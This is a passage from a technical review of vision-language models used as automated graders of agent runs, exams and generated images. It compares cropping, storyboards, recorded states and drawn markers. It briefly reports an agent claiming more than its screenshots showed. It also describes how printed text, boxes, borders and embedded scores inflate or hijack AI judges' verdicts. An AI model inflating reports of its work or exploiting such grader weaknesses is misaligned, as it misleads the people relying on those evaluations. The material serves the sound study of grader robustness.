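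Photos caused a different problem in a task about finding a family-friendly recreation area. The agent had seen photos of the area but claimed more than they showed. Two graders worked from lists that left out the photos, so they concluded that the agent had never seen the evidence. The third accepted the unsupported claims. Qwen3-VL-235B agreed with people 86% of the time on tasks that depended on visual cues, compared with 95% on tasks that mainly required matching the user's words to a site's labels. There were 42 trajectories of each kind, so the difference is only four trajectories, but it is consistent with the individual cases.

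### Graders that choose what to open

A grader can also select the evidence itself. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and picks the steps most likely to contain evidence for each criterion. It then grades the criteria from the screenshots of those steps and can request more. The paper compares this grader with a program that reads the application's state directly, such as the contents of a saved file or a settings database.

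On 120 completed tasks, the program's verdict matched the human verdict 113 times, while the grader's matched it 95 times. On individual criteria, the program agreed with the human verdict 97.3% of the time and the grader did so 92.2% of the time. The gap is wider for whole tasks because each has about seven criteria on average, and a mistake on one can change the overall verdict.

Wei and colleagues attribute much of the gap to errors that are tiny on screen. An agent may type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, or apply formatting to the wrong selection. It may also edit a field in a collapsed panel that is only partly visible. In a terminal, the important lines may have scrolled out of view. Selecting better screenshots would help only if one of them shows the error clearly. Otherwise the pipeline needs another kind of evidence, such as the saved file.

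The comparison somewhat favors the program. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because a program could not reliably check every criterion. In a diagram, for example, a program may confirm that an arrow exists but not that it visibly connects the right two boxes. A grader with screenshots is better suited to such criteria. The experiment also doesn't separate errors in choosing steps from errors in reading the chosen images.

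Lù and colleagues tested retrieval more directly by running eight models in two ways. First, each model received the whole trajectory in a single call, with screenshots shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels and, for some models, packed four to an image. Second, each model worked as a coding agent that could search the action log and open screenshots. On the harder part of the benchmark, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9%, the best result of any grader, but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. Overall, four models did better with tools and four did worse, and three of the four gains were under three points.

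The way tasks were classed as hard may have made tools look less helpful. Lù and colleagues classed a task as hard when three open-weight models using tools often got it wrong, and one of those models was a larger relative of Qwen 3.6 27B. But the pattern was the same on the easier tasks, where tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 84.4% to 92.6% and lowered Qwen's from 96.0% to 93.6%.

The software that runs the model also affects the score. With the same prompt and tasks, Qwen scored 71.6% in the agent program Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. These programs differ in how they manage context and present tools. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of the difference between retrieval and a single call comes from choosing screenshots and how much comes from the rest of the setup.

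Retrieval reduced the number of images graders viewed, but not necessarily the number of tokens they used. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per trajectory, yet it used about 514,000 input tokens and cost 40 cents, probably because each of its 19 tool calls sent the earlier conversation again. By comparison, 121 screenshots at the reduced size would take about 28,000 tokens at the Claude rate. Some graders also opened too few screenshots. Gemma 4 31B opened one on average, the minimum the prompt asked for, and its balanced accuracy on the hard tasks was 46.8%, no better than guessing.

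Graders with similar overall scores can make different errors. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 72% of the successes and rejected 90% of the failures, while Qwen in a single call accepted 94% of the successes and rejected 62% of the failures. If the verdicts decide which work a human reviews, GPT-5.5 would send more good work to reviewers, and Qwen would let through almost four times as many of these failures.

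### One image or several

After selecting the steps, a builder must also decide how to arrange the frames. Combining them into one storyboard reduces the number of images, and some models can't fit a long record otherwise. Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement in GridWM-Judge, the benchmark discussed earlier in which GPT-5.4 was consistent and GPT-4o was erratic.

The benchmark uses MiniGrid, a simulator of small two-dimensional rooms in which an agent picks up objects, opens doors and looks for a goal. A planning program first produces a successful run. The researchers then change one thing in the starting room, such as removing the object the agent must collect, and replay the same actions, which now fail. The simulator confirms both outcomes, so no one has to label the runs by hand. The grader receives frames from key moments, such as picking up a key or opening a door, and judges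 whether the run achieved the stated goal.

A grader gets credit for a pair only if it accepts the successful run and rejects the failed one. Over G pairs, the score is D = (1/G) Σ A_g C_g, where A_g is 1 if the grader accepts the success in pair g and C_g is 1 if it rejects the failure; each is 0 otherwise. A grader that always gives the same verdict scores zero. One that ignores the images and accepts each run at random with probability q scores q(1 − q) on average, which is at most 0.25.

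Zhang and colleagues ran ten models on 18 pairs in each layout. These five show the range of results:

| Model | Successes accepted, one image | Successes accepted, separate images | Pairs correct, one image | Pairs correct, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 59% | 0% | 53% |
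| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o was a fairly good grader when given separate images and nearly useless otherwise. GPT-5.4 was perfectly consistent but judged only one pair in 18 correctly. In the storyboard layout, Qwen3-32B accepted every success and every matching failure.

The figures for GPT-5.4 depend heavily on the sample. On a larger set of 442 pairs, it accepted 52% of the successes and rejected 63% of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of about 58%. Its perfect consistency also did not hold when Zhang and colleagues pooled successful and failed runs, where its verdicts matched across layouts only 66% of the time.

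### How strong the layout evidence is

Across the ten models, the mean share of pairs judged correctly rose from 0.163 with one image to 0.337 with separate images, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). Five models improved, five stayed the same and none got worse. With only five changes, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so even five improvements out of five could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence is too thin to settle the question, but it does not suggest a small or mixed effect on this measure.

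A more serious problem is that the prompt wording and run dates varied along with the layout, and wording alone can have a large effect. In a separate test on 98 pairs with identical images, asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a structured verdict instead of a direct one raised its acceptance of successful runs from 26% to 69%. Some or all of GPT-4o's change could have a similar cause.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individual verdicts changed. In 1,620 comparisons of successful runs, 35.7% of the verdicts flipped between the layouts. Separate images corrected 277 errors and introduced 274.

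When the benchmark also reversed the order of the frames, 136 correct verdicts became errors and 92 errors became correct verdicts, out of 1,080 matched comparisons. The reversal therefore changed whether the verdict was correct in 21% of comparisons and lowered accuracy by four percentage points. Mild image noise changed correctness in 12% of comparisons, and small adjustments to color or contrast did so in 9%. These two rates give a rough baseline for how often minor image changes affect correctness, and reversing the order clearly exceeds it.

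However, when the researchers divided these tests into 180 narrower comparisons and applied Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests, none was significant. The pooled figures suggest that order matters, but not for which models or conditions. Keeping frames in chronological order costs nothing, so builders have little reason to wait for better evidence before doing it. Whether to pay for separate images is harder to decide and calls for a test with the pipeline's own grader and prompt.

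### Replacing pixels with recorded states

In the last of these experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the grader facts from the simulator instead of images, using 98 pairs from nine grid environments. The grader first had to work out the objective from a successful example, then judge another run. The recorded states left out the exact objective, the reward and any sign of whether the run had succeeded.

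GPT-5.4 judged 46.9% of the pairs correctly with images and 76.5% with states. Adding the images to the states made no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 60.2% with images to 92.9% with states, and to 99.0% with both. Much of the improvement came from understanding the task better. GPT-5.4 identified the objective in 41% of cases from images and in 91% from states.

A simpler test suggests the same weakness. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to describe single frames, it scored 0.90 out of 1 for the agent's position but only 0.44 for what was in the square in front of the agent. A grader that misreads that square may be unable to determine whether the agent reached a door, a key or a wall, so its verdict can be wrong even if its reasoning about the task is sound.

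These results suggest that perception is a major bottleneck for these graders, but they don't measure what share of the errors it causes. The states may contain facts that are hard or impossible to recover from the selected frames, so the comparison may change the available information as well as the format. For GPT-5.4, the uncertainty range for the gain also includes zero when the calculation treats the nine environments, rather than the 98 pairs, as the independent units. Better perception would not fix every error either, since GPT-5.4 still misjudged almost a quarter of the pairs when it was given states.

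Many real applications can export something similar to these states, such as the text of a page, the contents of a file or a list of the controls on screen. Adding such a record to a few selected screenshots is worth testing, because the record can provide exact values while the images show layout and appearance.

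## Cropping images to the relevant region

Most of a scanned page or screenshot is irrelevant to any one verdict. To mark a short answer, a grader may need only a few square centimeters of an exam paper. Cropping to that region saves tokens and, unlike shrinking the page, keeps the handwriting at its original size, but it can remove something the verdict depends on.

### How image size becomes tokens

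The number of tokens grows with an image's area, so halving both width and height leaves about a quarter of them. *C²-Routing* (Lu and Chen, 2026) describes an image of 700 by 1092 pixels that Qwen2.5-VL-7B encodes as 25 × 39 = 975 tokens, or 94% of the 1,036 tokens in the input. A crop of 336 by 560 pixels from the same image would take 12 × 20 = 240 tokens and reduce the whole input to 301. Computation falls in about the same proportion, because a common approximation is that processing n tokens takes 2nN arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token.

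With some models, small crops reduce token use less. InternVL3 divides images into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and uses 256 tokens for each, so even a tiny crop takes 256 tokens. Enlarging a crop also offsets the reduction, because scaling each side by m multiplies the token count by m². If a crop covers a quarter of the page, doubling its width and height brings the token count back to that of the full page.

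A builder has to decide where to crop, how much margin to leave, what resolution to send and whether to include the full image. Fixed coordinates work for printed forms, but when layouts vary, a model has to choose the region for each image. A crop with a generous margin can still be fairly small. Adding a quarter of the crop's width and height on every side makes its area 2.25 times as large, so a crop that covered 5% of the page would then cover about 11%.

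### Grading one exam answer with and without a crop

*Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (McGinness, 2026) tested cropping on handwritten answers from the 2025 Australian Physics Olympiad. Despite the title, the experiment cropped the pages and drew nothing on them. The question asked which force makes a walking person speed up and slow down with each step, and the answer is friction. Graders had to output 1 for "friction" or something similar and 0 for anything else, including when the student had crossed out "friction" and written another answer.

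McGinness chose 126 papers at random from the 588 students who had agreed to take part. Eight open-weight models graded each answer from the full A3 double page and from a crop, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The figures show how often they matched the human markers, who had no disagreements on this question:

| Model | Full page | Crop | Full page, step by step | Crop, step by step |
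|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

McGinness reports that, without step-by-step prompting, cropping raised mean accuracy from 0.728 to 0.840 while reducing average tokens from 1,463 to 679 and computation from 41 to 17 trillion operations. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy rose from 0.734 to 0.817. Averaging the models' figures in the table gives accuracies about two points lower than these means, but nearly the same gains. Cropping improved accuracy in 15 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in none, which is good evidence that it helped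 on this task.

The task was nearly ideal for cropping. The answer was always in nearly the same place, so the researchers could use fixed coordinates, with enough margin to include writing off to the side. The grader mostly had to read a word or two, and cropping could remove a large, irrelevant diagram of a snail just below the question. A long derivation that continues on another page would be a much harder test.

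The benefit also depended on the model. Without step-by-step prompting, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.94 with or without cropping, so cropping saved tokens but did not improve its accuracy. Up to about 16 of its verdicts may still have differed between the two formats. Asking Mistral to think step by step added 29 points in both formats, compared with 13 from cropping. All eight models date from the first half of 2025, and stronger current models may gain less from cropping.

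### Legibility and distraction

Cropping removes other material from the grader's view, but it can also make the answer easier to read. The full pages in the exam study used about 1,463 tokens each, including text. If each token covered 28 by 28 pixels, the image of a 42-centimeter-wide sheet would be roughly 1,270 by 900 pixels, or about 30 pixels per centimeter. Handwriting is hard to read at that resolution. The estimate is rough because the models encode images differently, but better legibility may explain part of the gain.

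In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of removing the background from the effect of enlarging the relevant region. They took questions that three open models answered wrongly from the full image but correctly when also given a close-up of the right region, then tried simpler changes. On two benchmarks about small visual details, covering everything outside the region with a plain color fixed 23% to 38% of the failures, compared with 9% to 15% when they left a random region uncovered instead. Adding an enlarged crop of the region, made from pixels the model had already received, fixed 65% to 74%, compared with 1% to 2% for a random region. Enlarging the region therefore fixed more failures than removing the background, even though it added no information.

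The best enlargement depends on the content. Objects became easier to recognize as they were enlarged, up to about 6 to 12 times their width and height in the shrunken image. Text recognition stopped improving at about 4 times, and accuracy fell by 16 to 18 points between 8 and 32 times. Text also needed the original pixels more often than objects did, so a pipeline that grades handwriting should crop from the original scan, not a shrunken copy. These results cover only failures that a close-up of the right region could fix. The close-ups also turned between 3 and 53 correct answers into wrong ones for each combination of model, benchmark and resolution.

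### Where cropping lowers accuracy

Lu and Chen compared cropping with shrinking on 18 sets of questions about images. A small detection model chose each crop, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered from the crop alone. The figures show the change in score, in percentage points, from the full image at up to 1,024 tokens:

| Type of question | Crop | Full image at up to 512 tokens | Full image at up to 256 tokens |
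|---|---|---|---|
| Small details | +4.60 | −3.42 | −5.13 |
| Whole scene | −3.14 | −0.87 | −1.75 |
| Text and documents | −7.35 | −3.85 | −12.12 |
| Mixed | −0.94 | +0.10 | −0.72 |

The researchers in the exam study knew where the relevant region was, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with the loss on documents. A detector can miss the relevant part of a document, and many questions about documents depend on several parts at once.

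A crop around the right object can still be too tight. *Look Where It Counts* (2026) reports that, on questions about the relative position of objects, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.724 with tight crops around the correct objects and 0.803 with automatically selected crops. The tight crops removed the surroundings that show where things are. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) found that cropping every image helped with reading text but removed useful context for questions about the whole scene.

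Lu and Chen's system estimates the probability p_H that reducing an image turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and the probability p_B that it turns a wrong answer into a correct one. It returns to the full image when p_H − p_B is too large relative to the expected saving. This rule does not limit the sum p_H + p_B, which is the flip rate for pass-or-fail verdicts.

Across three models, the full system saved 36.5% of computation and lowered scores by an average of 0.46 points. Nearly all the protection against lower scores came from checking the shrunken images. The average loss was almost the same without the check on crops (0.45 points), so predicting when a crop will do harm remains difficult.

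### A crop that removes the deciding mark

Cropping an image of an exam paper can easily lose the answer. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, 2026) describes exams in which students write one capital letter per question in a printed table. Some write outside the cell, and some cross out a letter and add another.

Suppose the correct answer to question 7 is D. One student writes B in the question's cell of the answer table, crosses it out and writes D just above the table. Another writes B, crosses it out and leaves no other answer. A crop of the cell shows the same crossed-out B for both students, so no grader can tell from it that the first should pass and the second should fail. Grading replies without their source causes the same problem.

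A taller crop would include the D. If each cell measures 112 by 112 pixels and the model uses one token per 28-pixel square, the cell alone takes 16 tokens, and adding one cell's height above and below raises that to 48. But the grader may still be unable to tell which column a stray letter belongs to, because that can depend on the rest of the row. Cropping the whole row of a ten-column table with the same margins takes 480 tokens, which is still 48 per answer if the grader marks all ten answers in one call.

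In Grabowski's earlier work, a system that cropped fixed cells and classified the letters recognized 70.75% of them. Two Gemini models that read the whole answer table reached about 98% on 3,141 answers from 61 exams. Most of that difference may come from the better models, since the comparison changed both the model and the crop. Still, the 229 letters that an older detector misread and Gemini read correctly included answers outside the cells and crossed-out letters, which require looking beyond a single clean mark.

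### Sending the full image as well

Including the full image with a crop restores the context. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a crop from each of 50 images and asked it to relate the detail to the whole scene. At enlargements from 1 to 4 times, the model was right 72% of the time when it also had the full image, and 40% to 58% of the time when it had only the enlarged crop. This task strongly favors the full image because the questions are about the whole scene. In a broader test, four models chose their own crops on 29 benchmarks, and returning the full image with every crop raised mean accuracy by only 1.1 to 2.0 points.

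The number of tokens depends on the size of the full image. In the earlier example, a half-size copy would take about 245 tokens instead of 975. Adding the 240-token crop would bring the total to about half the original. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, in which the model starts with a low-resolution overview and requests sharper crops. Choosing the crop also takes computation. When Lu and Chen tested a system that sends a full image and a learned crop at up to 512 tokens each, total computation rose by 36% to 56%, and average scores fell by 1.2 to 1.6 points.

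A grader may also rely too much on the crop or neglect it. In an example from *LookWise* (2026), a model correctly answered "speeding" to the question "What is prohibited when driving on the street?", but changed its answer to "slow down" after receiving an added crop of a sign that read "SLOW DOWN!". *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) found that models tended to answer from the full image and neglect the crop, even when the full image was too coarse to show the necessary detail.

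### Letting a model choose the region

Finding a student's answer on the page is itself hard. *HG-Bench* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on drawing boxes around the answers in 500 samples of handwritten homework. The best model had an F1 score of 55.2 out of 100, and on 23% of the samples no model reached 50. The models put boxes on the wrong page, missed steps or boxed areas without handwriting. A small model trained on about 10,000 similar samples scored 75.0, so training a dedicated model may help a pipeline that handles many pages of one type.

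These scores do not directly show how many crops would be safe for grading. Zhao and colleagues count a box as correct if its overlap with the human box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box around exactly half of an answer therefore passes, while a box that contains the entire answer but is more than twice as large fails, even though it would make a much better crop. It would be more useful for a builder to measure how often the crop contains everything needed for the verdict.

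People may have to check whether a crop shows its target. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) compared an automatic judge with human labels on this task. On crops that models had chosen themselves, the judge agreed with people only moderately, with a kappa of 0.44.

Some image-quality graders choose their own crops. *Q-Probe* (2026) does this because small defects in a very large photo can be lost when a model encodes the whole image. It also has a rule against penalizing natural background blur, which could look like a defect in a crop that shows only the background.

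### Verdicts based only on crops

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *VisionQ*, studied graders that see only crops. They took figures from computer vision papers that compare the outputs of several methods and shrank each output to at most 512 pixels on its longer side. A grader saw two to four of these crops and chose the best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The answer counted as correct if it matched the source paper's claim, which nearly always favored that paper's own method.

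Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 21 graders, agreed with Vu and colleagues on 68.6% of 309 questions, compared with 32.2% by chance. The researchers did not test the same questions with uncropped figures, so this result does not measure the effect of cropping. It also does not show that the graders applied the criterion, because six of them kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy when asked only which output was better overall.

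The researchers also gave 126 of the questions to two people. For 79 of these, both raters answered again on a second screen that added the reference image from the original figure, such as the input photo. One rater's agreement with the authors rose from 58.2% to 64.6%, and the other's from 43.0% to 55.7%, net gains of about 5 and 10 questions. The added context probably helped, but seeing the questions a second time may account for some of the change.

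The raters could also answer "cannot tell". One did so on 0.8% of the questions and the other on 30.2%, although both had the same instructions. The graders' prompt required a letter, and they nearly always gave one, even when the researchers replaced every crop with a white tile. A pipeline that sends only crops could allow "cannot tell" as a verdict and send the full image whenever the grader returns it. With the average token counts from the exam study, this would save tokens as long as the grader returned "cannot tell" for fewer than 54% of answers.

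## Marking the relevant part with boxes, dots or labels

A box or dot drawn on an image directs the grader to one part of it and, unlike the crops in the physics exam study, keeps the surroundings visible. If the image keeps its dimensions, the marker adds no image tokens, so this uses fewer tokens than sending a close-up alongside the full image. The prompt can also refer to "the object in box 3" instead of describing a location in words.

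Marking up the evidence has side effects, though. A thick line or a label can cover a decimal point or minus sign that the grader needs. A grader may also read a marker as a claim that the marked thing is present and correct. Suppose someone asks an image generator for three flamingos and it produces four. Boxes around all four birds might help a grader count them, which should lower the score. But the grader might instead take the boxes as a sign that someone has already found the flamingos, and raise the score.

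### Boxes around objects in generated images

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested how graders react to alterations that don't change what an image depicts. They wrote instructions for an image generator and often changed some of the details in them before generating the image, so many images only partly matched the original instruction. People rated how well each of the 500 images matched, and the average was 2.57 out of 5. Eight vision-language models then scored the images from 0 to 5, with and without the alterations.

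For one alteration, a co-author drew boxes around the key objects by hand. These are the mean scores for two of the four groups of images that had objects to mark, with 100 images in each group:

| Grader | Indoor scenes, no boxes | Indoor scenes, boxes | Animals, no boxes | Animals, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
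| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.69 | 3.07 | 1.76 | 2.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 2.95 | 2.92 | 2.12 | 1.97 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 1.11 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 3.19 | 3.35 | 2.81 | 2.97 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 4.51 | 4.33 | 3.17 | 3.00 |

Across all four groups, boxes raised the mean score in 21 of 32 comparisons and lowered it in 11. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a box signals that an object was successfully included, even when the object's number or form is wrong, which would explain the rises but not the falls. Boxes may also help a grader notice objects it had overlooked, which could move a score either way.

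The paper's percentages make some of these changes look dramatic. GPT-4o's score for animals rose by 78%, but this was a rise of only 0.52 points from a mean of 0.67. GPT-4o mini's score for images of people rose by more points (0.75, from 2.32 to 3.07), although the increase was 32%. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. If the same scale ran from 1 to 6, GPT-4o's score would rise from 1.67 to 2.19, or 31%. Neither the percentages nor the points show how many images would cross a given pass mark.

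The means also don't show whether the boxes made the verdicts worse. People gave the indoor scenes 2.48 on average, so the boxes moved GPT-4o's mean closer to the human one. They did the same for LLaVA-OneVision, whose scores without boxes were far too high. The comparison is rough because the human scale started at 1 and the graders' scale at 0. Hwang and colleagues were measuring stability and did not report how well the graders' scores tracked the human ones. Their result is therefore good evidence that boxes can change scores a lot, but only weak evidence of how boxes affect accuracy.

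### Text and borders on the image

In another alteration, the researchers printed the full instruction on the image, such as a request for two hot air balloons on a beach. This raised the mean score for all eight graders in all five groups of images. GPT-4.1's means rose by only 0.07 to 0.12 points, but LLaVA-1.5 13B's mean for indoor scenes more than doubled, from 1.11 to 2.30.

These figures are somewhat inflated. For each grader and group, the researchers tried five positions for the text and reported the most effective one. If scores vary a little at random, the best of five will tend to look like an increase even when the text has no effect. The box results do not have this problem because the researchers drew only one set of boxes.

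A plain black border provides a rough check on whether the printed instruction's meaning matters, since it adds no words and covers nothing. GPT-4.1 mini's mean for indoor scenes rose by 0.23 points with the border and by 0.15 with the instruction, and the border had the larger effect in four of the five groups. The researchers had picked the most effective of seven border widths. For this grader, the effect of the text may have little to do with its meaning. For GPT-4o on indoor scenes, the border added 0.15 points, the instruction 0.50 and the boxes 0.91, so the words probably did matter. The researchers didn't test how much scores change when the same call is repeated, which would have been a better baseline.

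Not every printed claim worked. The words "Reference Image" lowered GPT-4o's mean in all five groups, although they raised LLaVA-1.5 13B's in all five.

Printing a score on the image had a much stronger effect on small models. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, asked six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to rate the visual appeal of 700 street scenes from 0 to 10. Each image carried the text "Rate this image as X/10", with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When asked for a score without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B copied the number whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Scores from the least affected model, Gemma-4-E4B, still moved by 0.63 points on average. Asking for step-by-step analysis did not remove the effect. A teacher's mark on a scanned exam paper could influence an automated grader in the same way.

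Larger and newer graders seem steadier, at least when the text added to the image is not a score. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models grade written answers to questions about images, with and without the question or related keywords printed on the image. Their stability measure runs from 0, if every score moved as far as the scale allowed, to 1, if no score changed. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.93, GPT-5.1 0.91 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.90 with reasoning enabled. For an answer first scored 8 out of 10, a value of 0.93 corresponds to a change of about half a point. Gemini 3 Pro's scores also varied between repeated runs (variance 0.6), so much of that change may be noise.

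Graders may give printed words too much weight because they use the rest of the image so little. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that adding the image improved graders' accuracy by less than 3% on one benchmark and less than 5% on another.

### Pairwise comparisons and warnings

Comparing two images does not cancel the effect of a marker if only one of them has it. Hwang and colleagues generated a second image for each instruction and had GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of the two, showing each pair in both orders. In four of the five groups, the first set won no more often than the second. After the researchers printed the instruction on the first set only, that set won more often in all four groups. The prompt told the grader to avoid ties, which may have let a small advantage decide close cases.

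They also tried telling GPT-4.1 mini to disregard superficial changes that do not affect how well the image matches the instruction. These are its mean scores across four groups:

| Image | Standard prompt | With warning | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Black border | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.85 |
| Printed instruction | 1.44 | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| Boxes | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.79 |

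The warning made the grader stricter overall but barely reduced the effect of the border, from 0.14 points to 0.13. With step-by-step prompting, the border also added 0.13 points. This was a smaller percentage increase (7.4% instead of 10.4%), mainly because the starting score was higher. Boxes raised the mean by 0.07 points with step-by-step prompting, perhaps because the model used them to organize its reasoning.

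The experiment provides little evidence about whether a warning would help where boxes do the most harm, because GPT-4.1 mini hardly reacted to boxes under the standard prompt and the researchers did not repeat the test with GPT-4o.

### Marker style and image compression

A marker's appearance can matter even when the question requires a marker. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on two tasks. In one, the model had to say which of two marked points in an image was closer to the camera. In the other, it had to match a marked point on an object to the corresponding point in a second image. The standard marker was a small red circle with a label above it. The researchers compared 16 marker styles that varied in color, shape, size and label.

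Marker style changed accuracy by up to 21% on the same questions, and for each model at least one style gave significantly different accuracy from the standard marker. On the depth task, Llama 4 Scout scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash with red markers and lower with blue ones. Marker size and label position generally had larger effects than color or shape, and no style was best for every model.

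Some changes in ranking reflect only small differences in accuracy. On an older, smaller set of depth questions, a larger label raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy from 76.47% to 77.65%, which moved it from fourth place to a tie for third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the set had 85 questions, which fits the published percentages, the model got one more answer right. Replacing the circle with a square lowered its accuracy from 76.47% to 63.53%, or 11 fewer correct answers, which is harder to dismiss.

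Feng and colleagues measured question answering, so their results apply only indirectly to grading. A model can't determine whether point A or point B is closer without identifying the labelled points. A grader can often reach a verdict without using the marker, so the marker's style may affect it less. The results are more relevant to criteria that refer to a marker, such as whether the button in box 4 is disabled.

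Image compression, which reduces file size by discarding fine detail, can also affect results. When Feng and colleagues varied JPEG compression within a range where people can hardly see a difference, model rankings on the small depth set shifted, but only one pair of models swapped places on a more conventional benchmark. The small set exaggerates this contrast because one or two answers can change a ranking.

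In a grading task, Shalankin found that heavier JPEG compression (quality 30 out of 100) raised Qwen3-VL-4B's scores for visual appeal by 0.69 points out of 10. This is odd, since compression degrades the image, and it would bias a comparison between two systems that save their images at different settings. When the provider charges by image dimensions, compression does not reduce the number of tokens, so it saves only storage and transfer.

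### Where marking improves accuracy

Markers help most when a model can see the relevant objects but loses track of them. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini, on five tasks with 200 scenes each. In one example, GPT-5.4 mini described shapes by vague locations and counted one ellipse twice. When every shape had a number, it listed the ellipses by number and got the right total.

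Numbering the shapes raised counting accuracy by 6 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Shading the shapes raised it by only 1.7 points on average, and grid lines lowered it by 4.1 points. Adding numbers to clock faces raised accuracy at putting the clocks in order by 8.5 to 25 points. The gain depended on how many numerals the faces had. Mean accuracy was 38.0% when all twelve were printed, 31.8% when there were four, and 25.3% when there were only two, barely above the 23.9% for faces without any.

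*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar gains on puzzles in which a model draws a path across a grid. Printing coordinates in every cell raised Qwen 3.5 27B's accuracy from 8.2% to 40.0%. Two weaker models stayed below 1% however the researchers labeled the grid. Labels along the edges made Qwen 3.5 27B slightly worse at identifying the puzzle's symbols, so marks that help a model locate things may also make it harder to recognize them.

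These tasks involve no grading, but many grading criteria require the same skills, such as checking that an image contains exactly five chairs. Chen and colleagues also marked every element in the same way, whether or not it was the kind the question asked about, so the numbers gave no hint of the answer. Boxes around only the requested objects would give such a hint.

Two systems that supervise computer-using agents come closer to grading. In the first, a grader compares screenshots from before and after an action and decides whether the action worked. In *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined 223 failed runs that used a conventional grader of this type and attributed 61 of the failures to the grader's mistakes. In 43 of those 61, the grader misidentified what changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified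 the change correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

Their method targets the larger group. A program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered red boxes around the regions that changed, plus a blue circle where the agent clicked. The model then describes each change without being given the agent's intended action. It discards irrelevant changes, such as a clock updating, and the program redraws the boxes without them. The grader receives the intended action only after this step, then gives a verdict. The method improved the grader's accuracy by 7.11% and added about 13% to 16% to the time per task. Some of the gain may come from describing the changes before judging them, rather than from the boxes.

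The other system checks a click before the agent makes it. An agent may say it is opening a folder but give coordinates that miss it. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) drew a red X at the coordinates and trained a grader to identify what was under it. They hid the agent's description in 30% of the training examples so that the grader could not rely on it. With the full system, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash completed 50.4% of tasks on average, compared with 41.4% on its own. The system also gave the agent a running summary of its progress, so it is again unclear how much the X contributed.

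The markers in both systems record facts that do not depend on the verdict, either that pixels changed in a certain region or that the agent chose certain coordinates. A grader that trusts these markers is unlikely to go wrong. But if a box means "here is the requested object" and is drawn around the wrong object, a grader that trusts it may miss the error.

### Marked words in text

Text pipelines can mark words with brackets, asterisks or tags. This is useful in interpretability, where researchers try to explain what activates a feature inside a language model. Suppose the proposed explanation is "names of colors". A grader could read unmarked sentences and predict which ones activate the feature, or it could read sentences with certain words in brackets and judge whether those words fit the explanation.

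Brackets meant to show which words activated the feature change what the grader has to judge. Suppose the feature responds only to "red" in "the red car stopped". Without brackets, a grader can give the right verdict on the sentence without knowing which word mattered. With brackets around "car", it should answer no, even though the sentence contains a color. Scores from the two formats are therefore not interchangeable.

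Putting brackets around text carries a risk similar to that of drawing boxes on images. If a pipeline brackets the sentence in a source that seems to support an answer, the grader may overlook a qualification two lines later. The experiments on boxes and dots used images, so they do not show how large this effect would be in text.

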